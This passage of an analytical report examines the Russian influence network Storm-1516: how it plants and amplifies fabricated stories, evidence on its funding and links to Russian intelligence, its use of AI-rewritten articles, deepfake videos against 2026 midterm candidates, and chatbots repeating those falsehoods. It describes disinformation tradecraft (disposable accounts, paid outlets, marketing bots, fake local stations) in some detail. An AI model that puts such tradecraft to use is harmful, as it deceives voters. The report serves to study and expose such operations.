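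VIGINUM found that in 45 of the 77 operations, the story first appeared on a disposable social media account. Three of the YouTube accounts used in September 2023 had been created on the same day a year earlier, and the agency infers that the operators bought them from one supplier. It confirmed that foreign media republished the story in at least half of the operations. *The South African*, a news site, admitted that an intermediary had paid it about €620 to run a false story about Germany.

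Influencers can cost even less. According to Tuquero, an American who ran the X account AlphaFox told CNN that the pro-Kremlin propagandist Simeon Boikov had paid him $100 to post a fake video of Haitians voting illegally. Boikov had paid him about ten times before. At these prices, an article in a foreign outlet and a post by an American influencer would cost less than $1,000 in total. Linvill told Tuquero that with digital tools the whole process "is done in a couple of days by a handful of people".

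The operators have also amplified a story by placing it on more than 100 fake news sites at once. They have posted stories in the comment sections of outlets such as Fox News and the *Daily Mail* through at least 194 inauthentic users identified by NewsGuard. Some stories reach politicians with no known connection to the network. In 2023 JD Vance, then a senator, repeated a false claim that associates of Ukraine's president had bought two yachts with stolen aid money, according to *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), Meduza's summary of a Bloomberg investigation.

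### The hit-and-run story about Kamala Harris

By autumn 2024 the network had turned from Ukraine to the American presidential race, a change described in Defense One's *How a Kremlin-linked group is trying to sway American votes* (2024), which cites Clemson's research. VIGINUM counted at least twelve operations aimed at that election between April and November. One spread a false story that Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, had injured a woman in a hit-and-run in 2011.

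The story appeared on 2 September 2024 on the website of "KBSF San Francisco News", a station that did not exist. Call signs of West Coast television stations begin with K, so the name was plausible. A video showed a woman posing as the victim of the crash. Two days later, clips of her testimony were circulating on social media, where people could see them without visiting the site. In a fact-check the next day, PolitiFact gave the claim its lowest rating.

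This story took a shorter route than the Cartier story. The operators planted it on the fake station's site, which also made it look like local news, so they did not need to pay a newspaper in Africa. VIGINUM attributes the station's domain name with high confidence to CopyCop, a network of fake news sites that it links to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida police officer who moved to Russia in 2016. At least 18 of the 77 operations began on a CopyCop site or account, most of them after May 2024.

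Anyone could check whether KBSF existed, a weakness that the makers of the Brown video avoided by imitating a real station.

The woman in the Harris video appears to have been an actor. VIGINUM believes the operators recruited people to speak or perform in more than half of the operations, often amateurs who read out a script. It can be hard to tell an actor from a deepfake. VIGINUM classed the Walz video as a probable deepfake, while Farid and Linvill concluded that a man had performed it.

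### Who is said to run it

Microsoft regards Storm-1516 as a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency, according to DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026). The agency was businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin's "troll factory" in St Petersburg, and its staff ran fake American accounts during the 2016 election. YAC News, citing NBC News, reports that Storm-1516's video team probably works from an office in St Petersburg.

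VIGINUM could not confirm all of Microsoft's account, but found evidence that Storm-1516 and Prigozhin's organisation had worked together. Storm-1516 twice promoted websites that the French agency attributes with high confidence to Prigozhin's organisation, ten days after they were registered in one case and five days in the other. VIGINUM argues that this would have been impossible without coordination. At least 17 of the foreign outlets that republished Storm-1516 stories had also carried material for Prigozhin's organisation. This is weaker evidence than the websites, because two unrelated groups could have found the same few newspapers willing to take money.

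The dates are consistent with the network being a successor organisation, although Prigozhin's death can't explain its launch. The first video on VIGINUM's list appeared three days before he died in a plane crash on 23 August 2023. His media business had been breaking up since his failed mutiny in June, so some of its staff may already have been looking for new work.

The evidence about Dougan is technical and easier to check. Linvill and Warren found that when DC Weekly's current site went online in April 2021, its domain pointed to the same internet address as Dougan's personal website and several of his other projects. A shared address alone would prove little, since hosting companies often put unrelated customers on the same machine, but DC Weekly also shared a security certificate with a firm of Dougan's, and an early registration record named the owner as "Mark Dugan".

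By March 2025, VIGINUM had connected at least 293 current and former sites to this infrastructure, including at least 84 domain names that Dougan registered on a single day in May 2024. VIGINUM holds him responsible for registering and maintaining the sites and thinks he may also help create the stories.

The European Union sanctioned Dougan in December 2025. Russia gave him a state medal the same month, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks*. Dougan denies any link to the Russian government. He replied "Storm? Never heard of it" when NewsGuard asked him about the network's campaign against France and Germany.

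CopyCop and Storm-1516 overlap so much that some writers treat them as one. *CopyCop Expands Russian Disinformation Campaigns with 300 New Fake Websites in 2025* (Apostol, 2025) uses the names interchangeably. VIGINUM keeps them apart because other Russian operations also publish on Dougan's sites. A story on a CopyCop site is therefore evidence of a Russian connection, but it doesn't establish that Storm-1516 produced it.

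### Money, sanctions and military intelligence

Governments have been more specific than researchers about who funds the operation. On 31 December 2024, the United States sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank founded by the nationalist philosopher Aleksandr Dugin, and its director, Valery Korovin. The U.S. Treasury's announcement, *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, states that the centre directed and subsidised deepfakes about candidates in the 2024 election. It also states that an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had directed Korovin and his staff.

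According to the Treasury, the GRU helped pay for at least 100 fake news sites, a server that ran AI tools, and the rent on the apartment that housed the server. The centre built its own server so that foreign hosting companies could not shut it down. Some of the money went to people in the United States who helped the operation, but the Treasury did not name them.

The announcement doesn't mention Storm-1516 or Dougan, but it alleges that the centre manipulated a video to make baseless accusations against a vice-presidential candidate, which sounds like the Walz video. Shortly afterwards, GZERO Media's *Questions remain after sanctions on a Russian disinformation network* asked whether the sanctioned effort and Storm-1516 were the same, and noted that Russian officials had denied the allegations.

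Britain made the connection explicit when it sanctioned the centre and Dugin in December 2025. The UK government's *New UK action against foreign information warfare* (2025) states that the centre has links to Russian intelligence and "has coordinated support for" Storm-1516, which is a narrower claim than saying it runs the network. The May 2026 update, *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare*, keeps that wording and notes that some of the analysis comes from open sources. The British statement may therefore be based partly on the published research it appears to confirm.

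The *Washington Post* had reported a similar arrangement in October 2024, using documents from a European intelligence service. The documents identified the GRU officer as Yury Khoroshenky of Unit 29155, which Western governments and investigators associate with sabotage and attempted assassinations. According to them, he had sent Dougan money since April 2022 and regularly met him and Korovin.

VIGINUM could not confirm that Khoroshenky, his unit or the think tank directly took part in Storm-1516. It did find the programme of an October 2022 conference in Moscow, where Dougan and Korovin also appeared, which gave the think tank's deputy director a surname very similar to Khoroshenky's. Leaked personal data listed a Khoroshenky with the same first name and patronymic at the address of GRU headquarters. These are good leads, but the identification assumes that the two surnames belong to the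 same man and that the leaked data is accurate.

French investigators at VIGINUM wrote only that a Russian intelligence service potentially coordinated the network. The French Foreign Ministry went further on the day VIGINUM published its report. Its statement, *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025), described the network as "created by Russia as part of its information war".

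Bloomberg's April 2026 investigation added claims from Ukrainian intelligence that Unit 29155 had paid for the network's servers and AI tools. Summaries of the investigation differ on Khoroshenky's role. Meduza says he coordinates Storm-1516 itself, while The Ukrainian Week says he coordinates between the network and the hacker group Ember Bear. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in linking the network to Unit 29155, although that does not make its information wrong.

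The claim of GRU funding comes from the American, British and Ukrainian governments, but outsiders cannot tell whether each saw separate evidence or they shared some of it. The public evidence is strongest for Dougan's websites and weakest for the chain of command above them.

### What AI changed at DC Weekly

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and Warren, 2025), published in *PNAS Nexus*, studied what AI does for a real influence operation. It analysed 22,889 articles posted between April and November 2023 by DC Weekly, the fake Washington news site that carried the Cartier story. The team downloaded the archive before anyone had publicly exposed the site, when its operators had little reason to delete their mistakes.

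Until 20 September 2023 the site copied articles word for word, mostly from RT and the right-wing American site Gateway Pundit, and replaced the original outlet's name with its own. From that day the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere, largely by Fox News and Russian state media. One article included a leftover note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Other leftover text revealed instructions to take a cynical tone about the US government and favour Republicans.

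After the switch to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had slumped in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues cautiously used the busier months before the slump as their baseline.

The articles' subjects also changed between June and October. The team used a language model to score how strongly each article concerned a given topic, from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime, while the score for American domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. The scores for guns and crime still rose after the team controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine, although the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October could have caused part of the change.

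The evidence for a wider range of topics is less convincing. The team estimated how each article divided among 28 topics and calculated its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. The entropy is zero if an article stays on one topic and rises as it mixes more of them. The average rose about 55 percent, from 0.29 to 0.45, which the paper describes as almost double. More importantly, the average measures how mixed the individual articles were, so a site with a thousand articles on a thousand different subjects would score zero if each article stuck to one. The site's new use of mainstream and translated Russian sources is more direct evidence that it covered a wider range of subjects.

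In a survey experiment, the team compared readers' reactions to articles from before and after the switch. The AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones, and readers found the site no less credible. The operators had therefore increased their output without an apparent loss of quality compared with the copied articles they had used before.

Wack and colleagues acknowledge that the operators may have changed other things at the same time, such as the number of staff. The study had no comparable site without AI to serve as a control. Most of the articles were rewritten news that helped DC Weekly look genuine, and only a few carried the network's invented stories, so the 2.4-fold increase in articles doesn't mean that fabrications increased by the same factor. The study covers only text, so its results don't apply directly to videos like those of 2026.

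### To France and Germany, and back

After Trump's victory in 2024, the network largely left American politics alone. *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine’s European Allies Funding its Defense* (Huet, Wolf and Maitland, NewsGuard, 2026) found eleven false claims about the United States in 2024 and only one in 2025. Claims about France and Germany rose from 12 to 30 over the same period, and four more followed in the first two months of 2026. The 34 claims since January 2025 had drawn 274 million views on X.

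The campaign grew during 2025 mainly because the network produced more claims. In the first half of the year, 12 claims about the two countries drew 97 million views, and in the second half, 18 claims drew 147 million. Claims averaged about eight million views each in both periods.

Huet and colleagues attribute the move to Europe to a change in who funds Ukraine's defence. American aid fell by 99 percent in 2025, while European military aid rose by 67 percent compared with the average of the previous three years. Another possible explanation is the election calendar, since Germany voted in February 2025 and the United States had no federal general election that year. VIGINUM found that between mid-November 2024 and early January 2025, CopyCop's operators registered more than 100 domain names for use against Germany.

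Elections help explain some of Storm-1516's targets. DFRLab examined 45 campaigns against Armenia, which held a parliamentary election in June 2026, and Meduza reports several dozen fakes about Hungary, which voted that April. But France had no national election in 2025 and still faced more claims than Germany. In the first three months of 2026, the network produced stories at twice the rate of a year earlier.

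From July 2025, the operators repeatedly copied the names and logos of real news outlets, whereas they had previously preferred to invent local ones. They also put the names of real French journalists on articles the journalists had not written.

Bloomberg predicted in April 2026 that Russia would step up its efforts before the American midterms. If researchers are right that Storm-1516 was behind the Talarico and Brown videos, it returned to American elections that October with methods it had practised in Europe. The timing would be consistent with an effort to influence American aid to Ukraine, because the new Congress would vote on future spending for it.

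### Matryoshka, a separate operation

Another Russian operation was already attacking Democrats by then. In early September the Bot Blocker project, which tracks pro-Russian bots, warned of AI-generated videos of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher telling Americans not to vote for Democrats. The project attributed the videos to Matryoshka, also called Operation Overload, which produces fake clips credited to news outlets or celebrities. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) describes Matryoshka and Storm-1516 as different networks.

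French officials separate them too. In an interview with the French research institute IRIS (2026), VIGINUM's deputy head listed them as two of the four foreign operations that had targeted France's local elections in March. Microsoft uses a separate label, Storm-1679, for Matryoshka.

Storm-1516 usually builds a detailed story around a supposed witness or document and then finds other people to spread it, while Matryoshka produces many clips and makes them look popular. Matryoshka's posts on X can reach 200,000 views in the first hour and then get no more, with hardly any likes or reposts. Bloomberg attributed this pattern to fake engagement. Huet and colleagues found that Matryoshka's videos typically spread much less than Storm-1516's.

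However, Storm-1516's formats overlap with Matryoshka's. Matryoshka has long put real broadcasters' logos on its clips, and Storm-1516 now imitates real outlets too. A fake newscast like the one about Brown could have come from either operation, so researchers need more than its format to attribute it.

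## The evidence that links the videos to Storm-1516

Storm-1516 very probably made the Talarico video and probably made the Brown video. No reliable source appears to have attributed the Jackson clip. The public evidence in all three cases is circumstantial and includes no leaked order, payment record or confession. The videos resemble earlier fakes, and accounts that spread those fakes also spread the videos.

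Most of the judgments come from organisations that study influence operations professionally, such as Graphika and Linvill's group at Clemson. One comes from the Gnida Project, an anonymous research group that posts its findings on X.

| Who links the video to Storm-1516 | Video | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Graphika, 21 October | Talarico | High confidence |
| Gnida Project | Talarico, and Brown on 26 October | Press accounts mention no confidence level |
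| NewsGuard, 27 October | Brown | "Appears to be" the network's work |
| Darren Linvill, 27 October | Talarico and Brown | Likely |
| YAC News, 2 November | Talarico, Brown and Jackson | States it as fact |

YAC News reported that Graphika assessed with high confidence that Storm-1516 had made the Talarico video, and considered it "very likely" a deepfake. Neither term means certainty. American intelligence agencies use "high confidence" to describe the quality of the evidence behind a judgment and "very likely" to mean a probability of roughly 80 to 95 percent, though Graphika may use the terms differently.

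### Accounts that had shared earlier fakes

Linvill's most specific finding is that accounts sharing the new videos had also shared earlier Storm-1516 content, as he told the AP in a story carried by MPR News. This is better evidence than a resemblance between videos, because someone copying the network's style would not automatically get the same accounts to share their videos.

The strength of this evidence depends on details that the AP story leaves out, including how many accounts Linvill found, which of the two videos they shared and how quickly. An account that reposts a video within minutes of its appearance may well belong to the operators or someone working for them, while one that shares it the next day could belong to an ordinary partisan. The 2024 Walz video had millions of views, so plenty of Americans must have shared Storm-1516 material without knowing where it came from. Many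 of them would have shared a damaging video about Talarico, whoever made it.

When the accounts that spread a new video have also shared earlier Storm-1516 fakes, the number of accounts matters much less than whether they are independent of each other. If 30 percent of the users who share this sort of video had shared an earlier Storm-1516 fake, the chance that ten unconnected users had all done so would be 0.3 to the power of ten, or about one in 170,000, and coincidence would be a very poor explanation. But if one person controlled all ten accounts, they would behave like a single account, and the chance would be 30 percent.

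According to Sellers, about 15 marketing bots, automated accounts that promote whatever a customer pays for, reposted the Talarico video soon after it appeared. Storm-1516 has paid for promotion before. If the same bots had promoted its earlier videos, this would show that the same supplier promoted them all, though not necessarily for the same customer.

An unconnected forger would therefore have had to hire the same bots as Storm-1516, either by chance or after studying how the network works. This is possible but requires more than copying a video. X could probably resolve the question with its login and payment records, which outside researchers cannot see.

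### What the two formats can show

A staged confession by a supposed former pupil is highly characteristic of Storm-1516, which used the same story against Walz in 2024. *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, by Jessica Brandt for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the Talarico video as almost exactly the same tactic. Brandt used to direct the Foreign Malign Influence Center, the US intelligence office that tracked such operations, but wrote as an outside expert and relied on Graphika and other researchers for the attribution.

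The Walz video was famous, which weakens this evidence. Journalists had explained in detail how it worked, so anyone who wanted to smear another former teacher could have copied it. An American forger would even have had a good reason to do so, since researchers would be likely to blame Russia. The resemblance makes Storm-1516 the obvious suspect, but the case for ruling out an imitator depends mostly on the accounts.

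The fake newscast about Brown is much less distinctive. On 21 September, Graphika's *Russia-Aligned Influence Operation Targets US Midterm Candidates, German State Elections* described a set of videos that had attacked nine Democratic politicians earlier that month, including Brown, Talarico and Jackson. Some videos in the wider campaign imitated news outlets, including the BBC, CNN and Politico. Graphika attributed the campaign with high confidence to Operation Overload, also known as Matryoshka, and to the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which Prigozhin founded.

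The choice of Brown as a target therefore does no more than the newscast format to tell the two operations apart.

The details point somewhat more towards Storm-1516. Overload's September clips borrowed national and international brands and used footage of celebrities, whereas the Brown video imitated a local station and had supposed witnesses make its accusation. Storm-1516's 2024 story about Kamala Harris also combined local news with a false witness. Matryoshka's clips attract almost no reposts, but the AP found copies of the October videos that had hundreds of shares. However, the AP did not specify which video those copies showed, and an operation can change its methods.

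Press coverage has sometimes blurred the distinction. *How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections* (Gordon, 2026) connects Storm-1516 with clips of Julia Roberts and the hashtag #AllDemocratsAreCriminals, but Graphika had attributed videos with that hashtag to Overload and the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Readers who take the celebrity clips as Storm-1516's work could easily overestimate how much evidence there is about the Brown and Talarico videos.

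Some of the videos Graphika examined in September claimed, without real evidence, that Democrats were running "false-flag operations" ahead of the midterms. These videos promoted in advance the theory that Democrats staged the attacks to make Russia look guilty. A campaign would take an enormous risk by spreading a sexual assault allegation against its own candidate two weeks before an election.

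### The pattern of amplification

NewsGuard attributed the Brown video to Storm-1516 because of its "format and amplification pattern", in a passage that Lead Stories quotes. The passage does not describe the pattern, so it is hard to judge how unusual it was. Lead Stories calls NewsGuard's points circumstantial, which seems fair.

The sequence for the Talarico video is clearer. A new account posted it, the marketing bots reposted it, and then larger political accounts shared it, including one with more than 185,000 followers. Storm-1516 has often worked this way, but so do many people who sell diet pills or cryptocurrency, because bots make a post look popular and an influencer gives it a real audience. The pattern would be stronger evidence of Storm-1516's involvement if the same large accounts repeatedly shared the network's videos soon after they were posted, and Linvill's finding suggests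 that some did.

Sellers's description does not include a familiar stage, in which fake or paid news sites republish the story. Those sites can provide some of the best evidence against the network, since researchers can trace their domain names and servers. A video that goes straight from a disposable X account to bots and influencers leaves less technical evidence, so attribution depends more on judgments about style and behaviour. The operators may have skipped the stage to save time, as voting was already under way.

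### Whether the researchers relied on one another

Several organisations reached the same conclusion about Talarico. YAC News lists Graphika, Clemson and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation. Meduza's *Deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for Democrats* (2026), citing NBC News, lists Graphika, Clemson and Alethea, a threat intelligence company. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if all four had worked separately, because they read each other's work and their idea of what a Storm-1516 video looks like comes largely from the same collection of past cases. If researchers had wrongly added an imitator's video to that collection, all four could repeat the mistake.

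Some signs suggest that researchers do more than copy each other. They disagreed, for instance, about whether the Walz video was a deepfake. They also don't attribute every smear of a Democrat to Storm-1516. Graphika attributed the September videos to a different operation, even though the videos targeted some of the same people.

An account called @X_Global_tv posted the Brown video at 6:58 pm UTC on 26 October, according to timestamps in Lead Stories' fact-check. The Gnida Project attributed the video about three hours and 20 minutes later, at 10:16 pm UTC, according to the time encoded in its X post's identification number. NewsGuard published its judgment the next day and cited the Gnida Project, so it may have relied partly on the earlier attribution.

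The Gnida Project may have attributed the videos so quickly because it was already watching accounts that the network uses, which would be good evidence, or because someone recognised the style and posted a guess that became popular. The group is anonymous, so readers cannot check its members' expertise or interests and have to judge it by its evidence and record. Linvill is easier to assess because he works under his own name and has studied the network since 2023, but he could have seen both earlier attributions by the time the AP published his view.

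### A verdict for each video

The attribution of the Talarico video to Storm-1516 is strong. Graphika made it with high confidence, Clemson and others support it, and the video's plot closely matches the Walz plot. Linvill's evidence about accounts also supports it, if that evidence applies to this video. An imitator would have had to copy the plot, steal a suitable identity and find some of the same promoters. Only new evidence, such as records tying the account to somebody else, would make an imitator the better explanation.

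Storm-1516 more likely than not made the Brown video, but the evidence is weaker than for the Talarico video. Linvill and NewsGuard both hedged, the Gnida Project is anonymous, and the format also fits Overload. Graphika's assessment of the Talarico video isn't direct evidence about the Brown video, because Graphika published it five days before the Brown video appeared. If Storm-1516 didn't make the Brown video, another Russian operation is a more plausible source than it would be for the Talarico video, so the Brown video's Russian origin is somewhat more certain than its link to Storm-1516.

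No comparable evidence links the Jackson clip to Storm-1516. WABI confirmed that the clip was fake, and Lead Stories did not attribute it to anyone. YAC News includes it in a sentence about fakes that Storm-1516 released, but the sentence links to Graphika's analysis of the Talarico video. Graphika published that analysis a week before the Jackson clip appeared, so it cannot be evidence about who made the clip.

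The maker of the Jackson clip is still unknown. The clip's resemblance to the Brown video is a reason to suspect the same people. However, the AP reported on the Brown video on the evening of 27 October, and the account that Lead Stories examined posted the Jackson clip nearly 18 hours later, at about 1:56 pm Eastern time on 28 October. In that time, somebody with no connection to the network could have read about the Brown video and copied the idea.

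### What Warner and Himes confirmed

On 21 October, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, said that Russia was running a disinformation campaign against Democrats. According to Meduza, they told Politico that they were drawing on a classified intelligence report they had received earlier that week. The report described how Russia was using AI to undermine trust in individual candidates and in the election as a whole. They thought that Russia might also target Republicans who support Ukraine.

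Neither of them confirmed that Russia had made the Talarico video. Warner did name Talarico and Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia as targets of fake AI advertisements. But Landay (2026) specifies in *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation* that Warner was referring to news reports, not the classified briefing. Sellers leaves this out, so the remark sounds like a disclosure from American intelligence.

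The dates also make it unlikely that the classified report covered the Talarico video, which appeared on a Tuesday, the day before Warner and Himes spoke. Analysts would have had about a day to notice it, investigate it and add it to a report for Congress. The report cannot have covered the Brown video, which did not exist until the following week.

It is also unclear whether the report covered the celebrity deepfakes. Meduza's headline connects them with US intelligence findings, but the article's information about them comes from the Bot Blocker project and Bloomberg. Himes said he could not give details because the material was classified. The lawmakers' statements therefore support the general claim that Russia was attacking Democrats online. This makes a Russian origin for the videos more plausible, but the statements do not identify any particular video.

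Matishak (2026) reports in *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* that both men hedged about how explicit the Kremlin's actions had been. Himes expected another briefing for the House committee the following week. The Brown video was circulating by then, but it is not publicly known whether it came up.

U.S. intelligence officials commented publicly on the Walz video in 2024. In 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had publicly identified Russian videos in past elections, did not respond when the AP asked about the new ones. The Trump administration had cut federal election-security work by then, so CISA's lack of response does not show that officials doubted the attribution.

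The Russian Embassy did not immediately respond to the AP or Reuters. Given its past denials, Moscow would presumably deny involvement whether or not it was responsible.

### From the network to the people behind it

Even if Storm-1516 made the videos, it would still be uncertain who ordered them. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes the network as "publicly attributed to Russia's military intelligence", and YAC News reports that Microsoft renamed the network after concluding that a Russian state actor was responsible. Both are judgments about the network, and applying them to a single video adds uncertainty. For example, if there were a 90 percent chance that Storm-1516 made a video and a 90 percent chance that military intelligence directs the network, the chance that military intelligence was behind the video would be 81 percent.

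Nobody has publicly identified the people who wrote the scripts, generated the supposed Zyon Lewis or dubbed the WOIO footage. It is also unknown whether an official chose Brown and Talarico or paid for a programme whose staff picked their own targets. A network that can produce a fake in a few days may not need approval for each one.

There is no published evidence of contact between the operation and Trump's campaign or any Republican organisation. YAC News, which is hostile to Trump and would have had good reason to report such contact, acknowledges this. Shalev and Sellers set the Talarico video beside Elon Musk's large donations to the Republican effort in Texas, but neither offers evidence that the two were connected, and a shared interest in Talarico's defeat would not show that they were.

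## How far the videos spread and whether they changed votes

The account @X_Global_tv posted the fake newscast about Sherrod Brown at 6:58 pm UTC on 26 October (2:58 pm in Ohio). Nobody has found an earlier post. According to the times that Lead Stories extracted, an account called @ROYALMRBADNEWS posted the same video more than seven and a half hours later, at 2:35 am UTC on 27 October (10:35 pm on 26 October in Ohio). The Gnida Project had attributed the video to Storm-1516 more than four hours before this second post.

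@ROYALMRBADNEWS also wrote out the false allegation above the video, so users could read it without playing the video. The next day, the AP found copies of the October videos still online, some with hundreds of shares, MPR News reported. Hundreds of shares is a modest number for a story about one of the country's most closely watched races.

Grok, the chatbot built into X, gave a much larger figure. In the newsletter article *Even Grok Admits That X Is Promoting Lies*, Unger (2026) describes asking it on 27 October how far the allegation had spread. Grok listed four accounts that had drawn more than 3 million views and two accounts debunking the story that had drawn about 5,000. Two days later, it gave a figure of roughly 350 views for NewsGuard's own post about the fake.

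Chatbots sometimes invent numbers, and Unger does not mention checking Grok's figures against the posts. Grok also chose which accounts to compare. Even if its figures are right, a ratio of 600 to one on X exaggerates the overall imbalance, because many people read corrections elsewhere. The AP's story ran on the websites of news outlets around the country, and NewsGuard publishes mainly on its own site. The allegation probably reached far more X users than the corrections did, but nobody has reliably measured the gap.

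### The Talarico video's first day

The first Talarico post, which Lead Stories links to, went up at 3:10 pm UTC on 20 October (10:10 am in most of Texas), according to the time encoded in its X post number. The 15 or so marketing bots then reposted it, followed by larger political accounts. Sellers identified the one with more than 185,000 followers as Liberal Tear Creator. Even if each of those followers had seen the post twice, that would account for only 370,000 views, well short of the totals reported for the first day or so. Other accounts and X's recommendation system must have supplied much of the audience.

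Published view counts differ widely. Sellers and Shalev both report more than 500,000 views by 21 October, a figure Sellers credits to the news site Straight Arrow News. Jessica Brandt, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports more than 850,000 in the first day. On Election Day, Shalev (2026) reported more than 1.3 million in *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico. Tonight we’ll fund out if it worked*.

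| Target | Views | Date of the count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talarico | Over 500,000 | By 21 October | Posts circulating the accusation |
| Talarico | Over 850,000 | First day | The video, until X suspended the account that posted it |
| Talarico | Over 1.3 million | Reported on 3 November | The video, with no breakdown by post |
| Brown | Over 3 million | 27 October | Four accounts chosen by Grok |

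The three Talarico figures are consistent with each other because each is a minimum. The story was still spreading on the Wednesday, so a count from that morning could easily be hundreds of thousands lower than one from the afternoon. The lowest figure also seems to cover the most posts, which suggests that Straight Arrow News either counted early or missed some. If the two higher figures cover the same set of posts, about two-thirds of the views came in the first day. But the 850,000 may be for the original post alone and the 1.3 million for every copy, in which case comparing them reveals little about how quickly interest faded.

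Brandt writes that more than 850,000 people viewed the video, but X's public counter adds a view when a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, even if the user scrolls straight past, and one user can add several views. Probably fewer people saw the video than that, and fewer still watched to the end. The count also includes viewers outside Texas, journalists, researchers, and people who saw at once that the man on screen was fake. It leaves out people who, for example, heard about the accusation from a friend.

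For Storm-1516, 1.3 million views is a low count. A single post of the 2024 Walz video had more than 4.3 million, according to Michigan Public, and Huet and colleagues found an average of about eight million for each of the network's false claims about France and Germany in 2025. NewsGuard's earlier *Russian Propaganda Campaign Targets France with AI-Fabricated Scandals* gives 55.8 million views for five stories between December 2024 and March 2025, spread across 38,877 posts, or about 1,400 views per post. The network's largest totals come from many posts over several months, whereas the Talarico video had two weeks to spread before the election.

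### What the chatbots answered

Some people who doubted the Talarico video probably asked a chatbot about it. On the morning of 21 October, almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked AI systems whether Talarico had been accused of sexual abuse. According to Brandt's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, the false claim was repeated by Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and AI Overview, the AI-written summary above Google's search results. Brandt writes that only some of the systems repeated it, but does not name any that avoided the mistake or say how many times NewsGuard asked each one. Chatbots can answer the same question differently on different attempts, so the test does not show how often these three got it wrong.

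A video had accused Talarico, so the correct answer to the question was "yes", but saying only that would have helped the forgers. A good answer had to add that the video was probably fake, or at least that no established news outlet had reported the accusation.

Little reliable information about the video existed yet that morning. Researchers call this a data void, and it lets false material dominate search results and chatbot answers. Lead Stories still found no reports from established outlets when it searched Google News at 6:01 pm UTC on 21 October, nearly 27 hours after the first post. NewsGuard's article debunking the video could not have informed the chatbots' answers, because it reported those answers and so came out after the test. Lead Stories published its own fact-check after NewsGuard's article.

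A data void can lead a chatbot to repeat a falsehood even if the chatbot was never trained on it. Training usually ends months before a model is released, so Gemini and Copilot almost certainly did not learn about the video that way. To answer questions about recent events, a chatbot typically searches the web and generates an answer from the user's question and text from the results. If the results include a dozen news reports and one false post, the answer will usually rely mostly on the reports. On 21 October, the false posts were online before any news reports had been published. The chatbot could still have warned that it had little information, and Brandt argues that AI companies should make their products do this.

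AI Overview's answer is odder, because the pages it cited did not mention the accusation. The claim may have come from posts that the summary did not cite, or the model may have treated the wording of the question as fact. The citations might have made users trust the answer more, unless they clicked through and saw that the pages did not support it.

Before the midterms, NewsGuard had repeatedly found chatbots repeating Storm-1516's stories. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that in July 2024 ten leading models repeated the network's claims 31.75 percent of the time. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on claims from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites, and the chatbots repeated the claims as fact a third of the time. By May some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the claims, citing other Russian propaganda sites instead.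 NewsGuard, where Sadeghi is an editor, has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells AI companies a product for blocking such claims. Its tests also use known falsehoods, so their failure rates don't apply to ordinary questions.

One of Sadeghi's examples closely resembles the use of Zyon Lewis's name. In January 2025 Russian state media invented a Danish pilot called Jepp Hansen and claimed that he had died in a Russian strike on Ukraine. Hardly anything online mentioned anyone else of that name except an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America, so the invented story filled the search results and several chatbots repeated it. A former pupil's name is useful to a forger for the same reason, because a search for it finds little else.

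Chatbots did considerably better in a more recent test, which used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia (Huo 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly debunked the stories. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, when Russia had shelled it, and every chatbot caught the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

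A study by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, also found that chatbots consistently disputed well-known election conspiracy theories, such as claims of rigged voting machines. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, adds that most of the chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated it.

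These results can be reconciled with the chatbots' failures over the Talarico video. Journalists and fact-checkers have written about claims of rigged voting machines for years, and the shelling of a famous monastery gets immediate coverage, so a chatbot can check questions about either against plenty of reliable text. On the morning after the Talarico video appeared, a chatbot would have had to judge the video itself, which the Brennan Center found most chatbots could not do, or notice that no reputable outlet had reported the story.

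Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the Brown claim. When Unger asked Grok about it, Grok correctly called the allegation a Storm-1516 fabrication. But this was one chatbot's answer to one person after researchers had exposed the video, and it clearly drew on their work because it named the network. It doesn't show how Gemini or Copilot would have answered before the Gnida Project posted its attribution at about 6 pm Ohio time on 26 October.

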